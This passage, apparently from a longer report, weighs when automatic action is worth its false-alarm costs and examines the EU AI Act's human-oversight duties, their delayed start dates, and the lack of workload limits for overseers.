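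The estimate assumed that machines were more reliable and did not measure it. It also left out the harm done by automatic actions taken when nothing is wrong, which can determine whether an automatic system is worth having. Suppose an emergency too fast for people to handle happens once in ten years and does 1,000 units of harm, or 100 a year on average. An automatic system prevents that harm but also acts twice a year when nothing is wrong. The system is clearly worth having if each unneeded action does one unit of harm, as when a machine tool stops for no reason, but if each does 100 units, the system does twice as much harm as it prevents.

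The other main objection is that designers have to decide in advance what the machine should do. During the Iberian blackout, automatic schemes disconnected customers quickly enough, but they were designed for a different problem. Machines can also mistake a friend for an enemy, as the Patriot missile system did in Iraq. Removing its crews would not have improved its identification. Giving the crews more time would have helped only if they also had independent information to check the identification against.

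Automatic action is easier to justify when it is easy to reverse, its trigger is reliable and the resulting state is safe. A machine can then take a limited first step, such as reducing a plant's output, which gives a person more time to make the irreversible decision. If the only useful action is irreversible, the evidence is unreliable and people have no time to check it, neither automatic action nor a human decision is acceptable. The remaining options are to slow the process or not to run it in those conditions.

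### The EU's duty of human oversight

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems but does not say how much work one overseer can do. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

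These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act lists, including safety components used to run electricity grids and road traffic, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Aircraft and cars mostly follow their own legislation, so Article 14 will not directly govern an airliner's pilot or a robotaxi's remote assistant.

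Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it sets no limit on workload or the number of systems per person, and no minimum time for the overseer to act. A regulator could reasonably argue that oversight is not effective if the overseer is saturated or needs more time than is available, but would have to show this case by case. The provision for a stop button also depends on the system having a safe state to stop in.

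No standard appears to set a general maximum for workload. ISO 10075, the international standard on mental workload, gives definitions, design principles and measurement requirements, but no maximum. The closest equivalents limit something easier to count, such as ten alarms in ten minutes or no credited action for 30 minutes. A universal limit on utilisation would be hard to justify because acceptable waiting times differ so much. A standard could instead require a provider to state the highest rate of requests it expects, how long people take to handle a request and how long each request can safely wait, and to test all three with the number of overseers it recommends.
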